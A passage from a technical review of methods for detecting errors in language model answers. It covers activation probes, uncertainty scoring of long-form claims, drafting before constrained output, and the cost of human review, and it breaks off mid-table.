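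Some formats show in advance where a probe should read the model's activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as "327+471=" and read the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the sum. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. If the two predictions differed, the detector reported an error. Most detectors of this kind were more than 90% accurate on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect sums.

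The probes might have been adding the two numbers themselves, so Sun and colleagues checked at which layers the numbers and their sum could be read. The numbers were easy to read at layer 5, but the correct sum could be read only many layers later. The probes therefore seem to pick up a partial result that the model computes but doesn't always output.

When the model solved word problems and wrote every step as `<a+b=c>`, detectors trained on such steps were 80 to 90% accurate. Detectors trained only on bare additions were about 85% accurate on the same steps without retraining. The equals sign probably explains much of this success, because it comes right before the sum in both settings, whereas reasoning in ordinary prose has no such marker.

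A long answer makes many claims, so it has no single answer token. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score every token and give each name, date or citation the highest score within it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, so training every token in the phrase as an error would teach the probe the wrong thing. Their training loss deals with this by combining two terms:

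$$\mathcal L=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, $p_i$ is the probe's error probability at token $i$, and $y$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The first term compares every token's score with its label and gives ten times the weight to tokens inside a name, date or citation. The second term uses only the highest score in each phrase $s$. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from every token and then increasingly from the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

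### Reading the activations before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoid the search for an answer token by reading the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. Their probe needs only two averages: the mean activation for questions the model goes on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and the mean for the others, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The confidence score is

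$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two means. They trained the probe on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and then tested it on other questions.

| Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country is this city in? | 0.73–0.88 |
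| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

The probes failed to transfer to GSM8K, but probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there. Success at recalling facts and success at solving multi-step problems therefore seem to correspond to different directions in the model's activations.

A probe that reads the activation at the end of the question depends less on the answer format. A model processes text from left to right, so if the format instruction comes after the question, that activation is identical in every format. But this means the probe gives a question the same score whether the model then writes a word or a page, so it can't detect an error that occurs in only one format or identify which of two sampled answers is wrong.

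Part of the probe's score also reflects how hard the question looks to any reader. On TriviaQA, a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, and nothing from the model, beat the probe for five of the six models. On questions about cities and notable people, the probe beat the classifier for all six. The probe therefore seems to capture something about the model's own knowledge, and that part transfers better.

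### Choosing the layer

Probes on early layers usually detect correctness poorly, but studies disagree about the best depth. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that performance levelled off around the middle of the network, Sun and colleagues got their best results in the last few layers, and Obeso and colleagues fixed their probe at 95% of the depth. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put the peak at 70 to 85% of the depth, but the layers they selected include the 8th of 32 in Phi-3.5-mini and the 16th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, both shallower than that range.

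It is safer to choose the layer using graded answers in the format the system will use, and then test the probe on other questions. When dozens of layers are compared, the best score is partly luck. Yuan and colleagues chose their layer by cross-validation on 100 problems. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chosen layer scored 0.918 on those problems but only 0.724 on 200 new ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.703 to 0.811, so 100 problems are too few to give a reliable score.

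### Training on short or long answers

How much a probe outperforms other detectors depends on the answer format. Obeso and colleagues had two Llama models write detailed factual answers, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or not. They trained linear probes on a mixture of these answers and short trivia answers.

| Test | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
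|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Long answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Short answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Short answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The probe leads by at least 0.11 on long answers, but token entropy does slightly better on short answers from the smaller model and needs no training. Developers therefore have more reason to train a probe for long answers than for short ones.

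The long-answer figures also contain labelling errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted mistakes in text from Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Such errors tend to move a measured AUROC toward 0.5. Even so, the probe isn't ready to run unsupervised. With a threshold that falsely flags 10% of supported items, the 70B probe caught 65% of the unsupported ones. Adding a small set of trainable weights to the model raised this to 72%. In a separate test on short factual questions, stopping the model whenever such a detector raised an alarm made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

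To test transfer, Obeso and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short or long answers and tested them on the other length. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short ones. On long answers, the probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 below those trained on long ones, however many short answers they were trained on.

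Length may not be the only cause. The probe trained on long answers was also trained on more varied examples, because a long answer has many labelled phrases, of different kinds and in different places, while a trivia answer has one. Whatever the cause, the training data should include long answers if the system will write them. Training on both lengths gave the best overall results.

Changing the model reduced probe performance less than changing the answer length did. When Obeso and colleagues used probes on one model to score long answers written by another, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own text. The comparison with changing the length isn't exact, because these probes used the additional trainable weights. But the result suggests that a developer without access to a model's activations could check its answers with a probe on an open model.

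### Text after the answer

A probe on the last token can also fail if the model continues after answering. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed true and false statements such as "Paris is in Italy" in prepared conversations. Probes on two 8-billion-parameter models transferred well between short conversations that ended with the statement, but very poorly to conversations in which small talk followed it.

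The probe's position explains this failure better than a loss of information about truth does. After the small talk, the last token mostly reflects the small talk. One remedy is to probe the exact answer token. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens instead ended every conversation with the same phrase, which asked the model whether the conversation contained a lie, and trained and tested the probe at the end of that phrase. Transfer from short to longer conversations improved greatly in every format they tried, but accuracy fell slightly when the probe was transferred between some of the short formats.

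Ending each text with an unrelated phrase, which asked the model to count letters, also helped, though less, so part of the benefit comes from making every text end the same way. The original phrase resembles the P(true) prompt, but the probe reads the activations instead of the probabilities of "true" and "false". This method needs no extraction step, only a short extra run over the phrase. Nobody appears to have compared it directly with a probe at the exact answer token.

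This improvement concerns the direction of the probe and not its threshold. Before training, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation of each format and topic. A live system that receives one answer in an unfamiliar format doesn't know that average. Suppose that a new format shifts every activation by the same amount $\delta$. Then the input to the probe's final formula becomes

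$$w\cdot(h+\delta)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+w\cdot\delta$$

Every answer's logit moves by the same $w\cdot\delta$, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But if the shift is 1.5, an answer with a predicted error probability of 0.30 in the old format gets 0.66 in the new one. A system that rejects everything above 0.5 would start rejecting answers it used to accept.

### How prompts and labels affect the probe

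In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the setup at a time. On two multiple-choice datasets, they asked Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to answer directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after long reasoning. One sentence of reasoning generally gave the weakest probes. Long reasoning gave somewhat better ones, which occasionally matched or beat those from direct answers.

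Srey and colleagues suspect that a one-sentence explanation adds stock phrases that carry little information about correctness. Many of their probes average over all the tokens in a response, so extra text can also dilute the signal. When they averaged over the answer tokens alone, some activation-based probes improved but several probability-based ones got much worse, so dilution can't be the full explanation. They recommend direct answers as the default, but on competition mathematics, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' ability to detect its errors.

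A probe's training labels matter as much as its prompts. Probes trained on grades from a language model had higher AUROCs than those trained on word-overlap grades, which fits the length bias that Santilli and colleagues found. On one set of science questions, the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L agreed with a human grader on only 55% of answers, compared with 94% for the language model.

The number of labels is less of an obstacle. Probes on the last token's activations were already useful with 128 to 256 graded answers, and more data improved them modestly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise got robust results from 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the full set of 48,540. Refitting a probe for a new format therefore requires grading a few hundred answers, provided that someone can grade them reliably.

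### Transfer to other kinds of questions

A probe can score well in the format it was trained on because it has learned something specific to that format. Srey and colleagues grouped seven datasets by answer format (short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice), then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, inside and outside its group. These are the averages for Qwen-3-8B.

| What the probe reads | Another dataset, same format group | A different format group |
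|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the question | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Variation between layers, plus token entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The first two are among the best probes when training and test questions come from the same dataset, but both lose most of their value outside the format group. The third has only three inputs, the entropy and two numbers computed from the activations that describe how much the layers differ, so it has less opportunity to fit patterns specific to one format. These results show that the best probe in the old format may be a poor choice for the new one. They don't show that the three-number probe is best everywhere, because the order of the methods changed considerably with Gemma-3-12B.

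The groups also contain different kinds of questions, so the answer format alone may not have caused the drop. The same limitation applies to *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026). Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models and six domains, including trivia, law, finance and code. Average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They conclude that each domain has its own error-related neurons. But the trivia questions require a free-form answer, the science questions a choice of option and the finance questions a sentiment label, so format changed along with domain.

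A probe can perform worse when only the subject of the text changes. Srey and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen-3-8B on 256 claims from long biographies. It scored 0.78 on similar biographies but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets of long texts, including descriptions of books, cities and films. Token entropy, which requires no training, averaged 0.68 on those eight sets. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills.

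In the successful transfers, the kind of token the probe read and the kind of task both stayed the same. The arithmetic detectors read the same symbol and were tested on the same skill in both settings, and the long-trained probes transferred between two kinds of factual answer. The probes failed when the last token was no longer part of the statement, or when the task changed from recalling facts to solving problems.

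### What a probe can detect in a chain of reasoning

Results on reasoning look contradictory because the probes were predicting different things. Yuan and colleagues trained probes on the last token of complete solutions to competition mathematics problems, to predict whether the final answer was wrong. In cross-validation on the 100 training problems, AUROC was above 0.9 for five of nine models. Only two of those five have scores on separate problems, 0.956 and 0.724.

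For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the end of the first reasoning step predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words in that step, so the probe used information that the word classifier didn't capture. The word classifier was given only the first step, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the probe's score on the full solution could be matched using the complete text.

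Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, made that stricter comparison for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model went back on a step, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count the probe as using information from the activations only if it beat the classifier by at least 0.05, and the margin was smaller at both sizes.

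A probe can also rank problems better than it ranks solutions to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. They interpret this result as evidence that the signal doesn't cause the model's errors, but choosing among finished solutions requires only a good ranking. A simpler explanation is that the probe mainly recognises problems the model finds hard. Wrong solutions did score higher on average than right ones to the same problem, but that comparison included only 13 to 24 problems per model.

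Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier correct result in the conversation with a wrong one. Probes detected the planted error with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in all five model variants. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for types of error left out of the probe's training, so the probe hadn't simply memorised what each type looks like. The same probes couldn't predict whether the planted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

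That second result is less certain than the first. The test covered about 86 problems per model, and the ordinary models solved no more than 31% of them without a planted error, so at most about 27 problems could count as newly wrong. With so few, the test could easily have missed a weak signal. Goel and colleagues also reused the probe trained to find planted errors, and a probe trained to predict the final outcome might have done better.

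A third task is to find the step at which a solution went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from various points in each wrong solution and measured how often it still reached the right answer. The failing step is the one after which it almost never did. They compared probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps $L$:

$$\text{predicted step}=\text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

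The fraction $f$ comes from other problems. With $f=0.75$, the rule picks step 15 of every 21-step solution. It does well because the median failure comes 70 to 75% of the way through. On 2,289 solutions from the smaller model, a probe trained to find the failing step didn't beat this rule in any of ten runs.

The activations may still contain information about the failing step, despite the length rule's results. The average of five probes beat the length rule under one of two training settings. Token position may also have reduced the probes' accuracy, because in about half of the solutions, the activations stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels were also noisy because they were based on only 4 to 16 restarts at each point.

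| What the probe predicts | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer wrong? | 0.72–0.96 on new problems for Yuan and colleagues; 0.81 for Subhnil and colleagues |
| Does the text contain a planted error? | At least 0.985 |
| Will the planted error change the final answer? | 0.47–0.53 |
| At which step did the solution fail? | No single probe beat the length rule |

These results are compatible because they concern different events. A model can detect an inconsistent number and still recover from it, and a solution can look unlikely to succeed without any one step standing out. A probe with a good overall AUROC can still miss many errors of a particular kind. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 81% of the wrong solutions that were recoverable until a single step made them fail. It missed 47% of the wrong solutions that were still recoverable at every point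 tested.

### Retesting, refitting and recalibrating after a format change

The evidence supports the following order of work for a developer who has a working probe for sentence answers and wants to switch the answer format to JSON objects or long explanations.

1. **Retest the old probe unchanged.** Run the same new questions in both formats, grade the answers by meaning, and compare the AUROCs. Include answer length, token probability and, for reasoning, a classifier based on simple features of the text. If one of these does as well, the probe may not be worth keeping. With 500 questions and 100 errors in each format, the test can reveal a loss of 0.10 but not one of 0.05.
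2. **Check the token.** If the AUROC has fallen, print the token that the probe reads in a few dozen answers. It may now be a closing brace or part of a polite ending. Moving the probe to the answer, or adding a fixed closing phrase, takes less work than collecting new labels. Either change alters the activations, so the probe will usually need refitting at the new position.
3. **Refit on the new format.** Start with about 250 graded answers and keep some from the old format if the system will still use it. Choose the layer again. All answers to one question must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the probe can recognise the question.
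4. **Recalibrate even if the AUROC hasn't changed.** Use graded answers that played no part in fitting the probe, and check how many answers the system can give within its error limit.
5. **Test on an unfamiliar subject.** If the probe falls below token entropy there, as the biography probe did, the system should use token entropy for such questions until the developer has graded some of them.

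## Separating the answer that is checked from the answer that is delivered

Developers have to retest and refit a detector when the answer format changes because the detector scores the same text that the user or program receives. A system can instead produce two texts, one in the format the recipient needs and one in a format the detector can work with. The length router does this in a small way, since its scores come from a second run. The designs below go further, and all of them require extra model runs.

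### Drafting freely, then constraining

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding:

1. The model answers freely, with whatever reasoning it needs.
2. The same model, or a smaller one, reads the question and the draft and writes the final object under a mask.

The mask blocks the same tokens as in ordinary constrained decoding. But with a draft in its context, the model already gives more probability to the tokens the format allows, so rescaling changes the probabilities less. This requires one extra model run.

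Reddy and colleagues tested six models on four sets of reasoning problems and counted an answer only if it was correct and valid. On average, drafting first raised accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the share of correct answers when each model answered a plain prompt without a mask.

| Model | GSM8K, mask only → draft first | MATH500, mask only → draft first | MATH500, free answer |
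|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% → 39.0% | 6.0% → 19.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4% → 73.9% | 15.0% → 38.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6% → 91.3% | 43.6% → 52.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9% → 83.0% | 28.6% → 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4% → 95.2% | 47.6% → 58.6% | 76.0% |

A detector that scored only the draft would miss every error made in converting the draft to the final JSON object. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.4% of the MATH500 problems correctly in free text, but only 52.8% of its final objects were correct (last column). If its drafts were about as accurate as its free-text answers, then for at least 18 problems in every 100 the draft was right and the object was marked wrong. Some of these may be grading failures, for example when a formula rewritten for JSON no longer matches the reference.

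The paper's confidence figures don't show whether drafting makes errors easier to detect. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, mean confidence was 0.393 with the mask alone and 0.527 with a draft. A higher mean doesn't imply that confidence is better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The two means also cover different text, because the second includes both the draft and the object.

One example in the paper suggests why the object's probabilities may become less useful. On a short algebra problem, the model assigned a probability of 0.46 to the wrong answer, 27, under the mask alone, and almost 1 to the correct answer, 14, after a draft. If the draft had ended in 27, the model would probably have copied it with the same certainty, as models do after ordinary reasoning.

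The drafts are therefore a better place to look for errors. Reddy and colleagues also sampled several drafts, took a majority vote and converted only the winner. With 13 drafts, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78% to 83%. A developer who already does this could use the share of drafts that agree as an error score without running the model again, although this use is untested.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

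When the user needs a page of text, a single score can't show which parts are wrong. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several ways of scoring each claim. The simplest has four steps:

1. Write the long answer.
2. Have a language model split it into claims, about 25 per answer in this study.
3. Sample $m$ more long answers to the same prompt.
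4. Use a small entailment model to estimate the probability $p_e(y_j,s)$ that sample $y_j$ entails claim $s$, and average over the samples:

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_e(y_j,s)$$

The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500 biographies and 400 answers about science and geography. The AUROC ranges below are across the five models, with the best version of each method. The costs are calculated for 25 claims and ten samples, or six answers to each question.

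| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model runs | Small-model comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with whole samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
| Link the claims of all samples in a graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | about 750 |
| Ask one question per claim and compare the answers | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |

The simplest method matched the graph to within 0.01, and five samples were nearly as good as ten. Asking questions required the most model runs and did worst, partly because a question made from a small claim can have several right answers. For example, a model might turn "Katherine Ryan was an actor" into a question about her profession, but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter.

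The system can also use the scores to change what the user receives. It drops the lowest-scoring claims and uses one more model run to write up the rest as a new text. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, this removed about 23 wrong ones and 27 right ones. The new text contains no sign that anything was in doubt. Bouchard and colleagues warn that this could make users trust the remaining errors more, so their software also reports the original answer and every claim's score.

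### Asking short questions about each claim

Comparing long samples with each other fails to reveal an error when they share a false premise. *IUQ* gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama-3.3-70B wrote a biography that described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a tower and two awards. Three of the five sampled biographies supported the claim that he was an Irish architect. But when asked only for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. All three answers were wrong, but the two that conflicted with the biography exposed the error.

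The method works as follows:

1. Sample five long answers and split them into claims.
2. Have the model write up to three short questions about each claim.
3. Ask each question three times in a separate session that doesn't include the long answer.
4. Have the model estimate how much the short answers contradict that claim and the claims before it.
5. Combine this with the share of long samples that support the claim, and carry part of the penalty forward to later claims.

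The last step is there because a model that has made someone an architect will go on to invent buildings. (As printed, the formula multiplies support by contradiction, which would give a claim with no support an uncertainty of zero. This is probably a slip, since the paper's worked example treats contradiction as a reason to trust support less.)

Across six models, adding the short questions to support raised average AUROC from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on general topics. In a control that compared the short answers with later claims instead of earlier ones, a little under half of the gain remained. So part of the benefit comes from checking for contradictions at all, and part from checking against what the model had already written.

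These gains are consistent with the poor results for questions in the previous comparison, because Bouchard and colleagues measured only whether the short answers agreed with one another. When *IUQ* used only the token probabilities of the short answers, its AUROC also fell well below that of support alone, to 0.705 on biographies and 0.600 on general topics. Short questions appear to help when added to long samples, but not when they replace them.

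The paper reports that the addition increases token use by 47%, but the total includes grading the claims against Wikipedia, which a live system wouldn't do. Without grading, the increase is 81%, and the whole check uses about 254,000 tokens for five answers of roughly 270 tokens each, or about 51,000 tokens per answer.

### Turning sampled answers into options

Models give their most useful probabilities when they choose among listed options, but a developer often has no list. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, build one from the model's own samples:

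1. Take the answer that the system will deliver and sample a few more.
2. Group the answers by meaning, using a small entailment model.
3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option per group, plus "None of the above".
4. Ask the model that question and read the probability of the letter that stands for the delivered answer.

With $n$ extra samples, the check takes $n+1$ extra runs, and the last one produces only one token. The table gives AUROC ranges for seven open models with eight extra samples. Natural Questions is a set of real search queries.

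| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.92–0.94 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Every sample as its own option | 0.87–0.91 | 0.74–0.79 |
| No samples, which leaves P(true) | 0.74–0.89 | 0.61–0.80 |

The samples and the grouping both matter, because the samples give the model rival answers to compare and the grouping stops different wordings of one answer from splitting the probability. The option probabilities also had lower Brier scores than P(true) for every model on both sets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With Qwen2.5-32B, using two extra samples was competitive with some methods that used sixteen.

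The method requires access to token probabilities. Cao and colleagues used base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but the option probabilities of instruction-tuned models may be less reliable. If every sample repeats the same error, the question has only one real option, and the method becomes little more than P(true).

Cao and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the option score from the activations, so the system doesn't need to draw samples when it is in use. On unfamiliar questions, this probe had clearly better Brier scores than one trained on graded answers, though its training required no grading.

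### When the two answers differ

The main objection to all these designs is that the checked answer may not represent the delivered one. A conversion step can introduce an error, as the MATH500 results suggest, and so can a rewrite. The model may also answer a short question correctly and then get the same fact wrong in a long text.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured how often a model gets a fact right in one format and wrong in the other. They wrote five factual questions on each of 600 topics and asked 16 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, each question separately and all five together. A fact counts as aligned if both answers are right or both are wrong. Signed alignment is the average score across facts, where a fact scores +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong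 and 0 if only one is right.

Nearly every model had an alignment of 73 to 78%, so its short and long answers differed in correctness on roughly a quarter of the facts. Every model got more facts wrong in both formats than right in both, with signed alignment ranging from −0.01 to −0.51. When only one answer was right, it was usually the short one. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth.

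Suppose a model's results on 100 facts are as follows. The numbers are invented but lie within the reported ranges.

| | Long answer right | Long answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer right | 28 | 16 |
| Short answer wrong | 8 | 48 |

Alignment is 76% and signed alignment is −0.20. If the system delivers the long answers but scores only the short ones, it will probably pass many of the 16 facts in the top right, because their short answers are correct.

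Comparing the two answers would catch all 16. When a question has exactly one right answer, a mismatch means at least one of the two is wrong, though it doesn't show which. A mismatch means little for questions such as Katherine Ryan's profession, which can have several right answers.

How well this warning works depends on the 48 facts that the model gets wrong in both formats. If it always gives the same wrong answer in both, the comparison catches only 16 of the 64 errors in the long answers, and its AUROC is 0.51. If the two wrong answers differ for half of these facts, it catches 40 errors and the AUROC is 0.70. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues count two wrong dates as aligned even when the dates differ, so their alignment figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. Recording whether the two answers match, as well as whether each is right, would show this.

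They also predicted alignment from the model's internals, with 76 to 78% accuracy on 240 pairs of answers. A live system couldn't yet use this method to detect errors, because it measures how much each part of the network contributes to the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer. The test also left out facts the model got wrong in both formats.

A model's stated doubts also don't carry over reliably between formats. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, paired short and long questions in the same way and told ten models to express uncertainty. The models did this for at most 6% of the facts they didn't know, in either format. Training Llama-3-8B on long answers raised that rate to 41% in long answers and 71% in short ones, but its accuracy on known facts in the short format fell from 89% to 61%. Newer models may do better, but the gap between formats is a reason to test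 both.

### Uncertainty lost between agents

The result of a check is useful only if it reaches whoever acts on the answer. When several model-based agents work in sequence, one often passes the next only a search query, a sentence or a filled-in field. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an uncertain decision then looks like a firm one.

In one example, an agent has to choose among three search queries. In the first case it assigns the queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in the second 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The entropy is 0.23 nats in the first case and 1.10 nats in the second, but the agent sends the same query both times. The next agent can judge whether the search results look weak, but it can't tell how close the choice was.

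Shi and colleagues tested what information a small Qwen model should pass to a second component after answering questions with a web search. They sampled 20 attempts per question and used semantic entropy to label the model as certain or uncertain. The second component had to recover that label from the answer alone or from the answer plus one of three additions: a numerical score, a written description of the doubt, or the first model's activations. It recovered the label best when it had the activations.

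This supports the argument that text loses information, but the label records whether the model was uncertain, not whether it was wrong. The comparison also depends on the choice of score, since passing on the semantic entropy itself would have recovered the label perfectly.

Passing activations requires access to both models and a way for one model to read the other's activations. An extra field with a calibrated error probability and the runner-up answer works between any two programs. Shi and colleagues accept that a plain score can be enough when the risk is simple. The need to pass on uncertainty grows with the number of steps. If five independent steps are each right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time.

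### Example: a medical coding assistant

An assistant might read a clinical note and have to return a single diagnosis code to a billing program. The note describes type 2 diabetes with numbness and burning pain in both feet. In the US coding system, E11.42 stands for diabetic polyneuropathy and E11.40 for unspecified diabetic neuropathy.

The table includes every run of the large model, even the one that writes the code. Its figures are based on an explanation with eight claims and five more samples of that explanation. Each claim gets two short questions, and each question gets three answers and one contradiction check. For the options, the figures are based on two extra samples and two groups of answers.

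| Design | Model runs | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code under a mask | 1 | The code's own tokens |
| Draft, then write the code | 2 | Mostly how easily the code follows from the draft |
| Five drafts, a vote, then the code | 6 | Agreement between drafts |
| Explanation, split into claims | 8 | Each claim in the explanation, but not the code |
| The same, with short questions | 80 | Those claims, and whether the model contradicts them |
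| Options built from samples | 6 | The code itself, against its rivals |

The 80 runs are the 8 from the row above plus 9 for each claim: one to write the questions, six to answer them and two to check for contradictions. The claim-based designs also use 40 comparisons by the small entailment model. The runs differ in length, since a draft may take hundreds of tokens and a multiple-choice answer takes one.

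The last design avoids the main objection by converting answers into codes before building the question. The assistant groups its three free answers and converts one from each group, which takes two runs. The options are E11.42, E11.40 and "None of the above", so the model judges the same code that the billing program will receive. For a single code, this is the most sensible design to try first, although the evidence for it comes from trivia and search questions, not medical notes. Splitting the explanation into claims makes more sense if a human coder will read it.

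Designs that check a draft or an explanation also need to check that the final code matches it. The assistant can look up the code's official description and have the entailment model compare it with the checked text, without running the large model again. For example, if the draft concludes that the patient has polyneuropathy and the code is E11.40, the draft was converted to the wrong code.

The assistant should send the error probability and the second most likely code along with its chosen code. If the billing program accepts only a code, the assistant has to pass notes with a high error probability to a human coder before it fills in the field.

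## Deciding whether detectability should influence the format

Sending doubtful medical codes to a human coder prevents some mistakes but takes the coder's time. A format that makes errors easier to detect is therefore worth choosing only if it reduces the combined burden of missed errors and the work of catching the rest.

Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose that a person reviews every flagged answer and corrects it if necessary. If an error that reaches the user costs $M$ and a review costs $R$, the average cost per question is

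$$C=M\,e(1-s)+R\,[\,es+(1-e)f\,]+K$$

The first term is the cost of missed errors, and the second is the cost of reviews, including those caused by false alarms. $K$ covers computation, waiting time and any inconvenience the format causes the user. AUROC affects the cost only through $s$ and $f$.

### How many errors a detector must catch

On ARC-Challenge, Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B got 9.50% of questions wrong when it answered directly and 2.33% when it reasoned first. With no detector, that is 95 errors per 1,000 questions against 23. To bring direct answers level with unchecked reasoning, a detector has to catch

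$$s=1-\frac{2.33}{9.50}\approx 75\%$$

of the errors. The reasoned answers contained only about 27 errors, a count that is uncertain by about ±10, so the true figure could be anywhere from 67% to 85%.

The number of reviews depends on the false alarms, and AUROC alone doesn't determine those. For a rough estimate, assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Then

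$$f=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s)-\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the AUROC of 0.860 for direct answers, catching 75% of the errors means also flagging 20% of the right answers. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

| Model and test | Errors per 1,000, direct → reasoning | Share of direct errors to catch | Reviews per 1,000 to draw level |
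|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 95 → 23 | 75% | 250 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 98 → 50 | 49% | 150 |
| Llama, MMLU | 192 → 84 | 56% | 230 |
| DeepSeek distilled, ARC-Challenge | 326 → 121 | 63% | 350 |
| DeepSeek distilled, CommonsenseQA | 407 → 276 | 32% | 190 |
| DeepSeek distilled, MMLU | 454 → 226 | 50% | 340 |

Reasoning needs none of these reviews but uses up to 512 extra tokens per question, which would cost up to about $5 per 1,000 questions at $10 per million tokens. On ARC-Challenge, direct answers with 250 reviews would be cheaper only if each review cost less than two cents.

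### When the cost of a missed error changes the choice

Parity may not be the right target, since a developer worried about errors can pay for more reviews. The cheapest rule is to review an answer if its probability of being wrong exceeds $R/M$, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. For example, if a missed error costs as much as ten reviews, the system should send every answer with an error probability above 10% for review.

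The table applies this rule to Llama on ARC-Challenge, using the same bell curves and leaving out $K$. Costs are in reviews per 1,000 questions.

| Cost of a missed error | Direct, with detector | Reasoning, no detector | Reasoning, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 490 | 230 | 220 |
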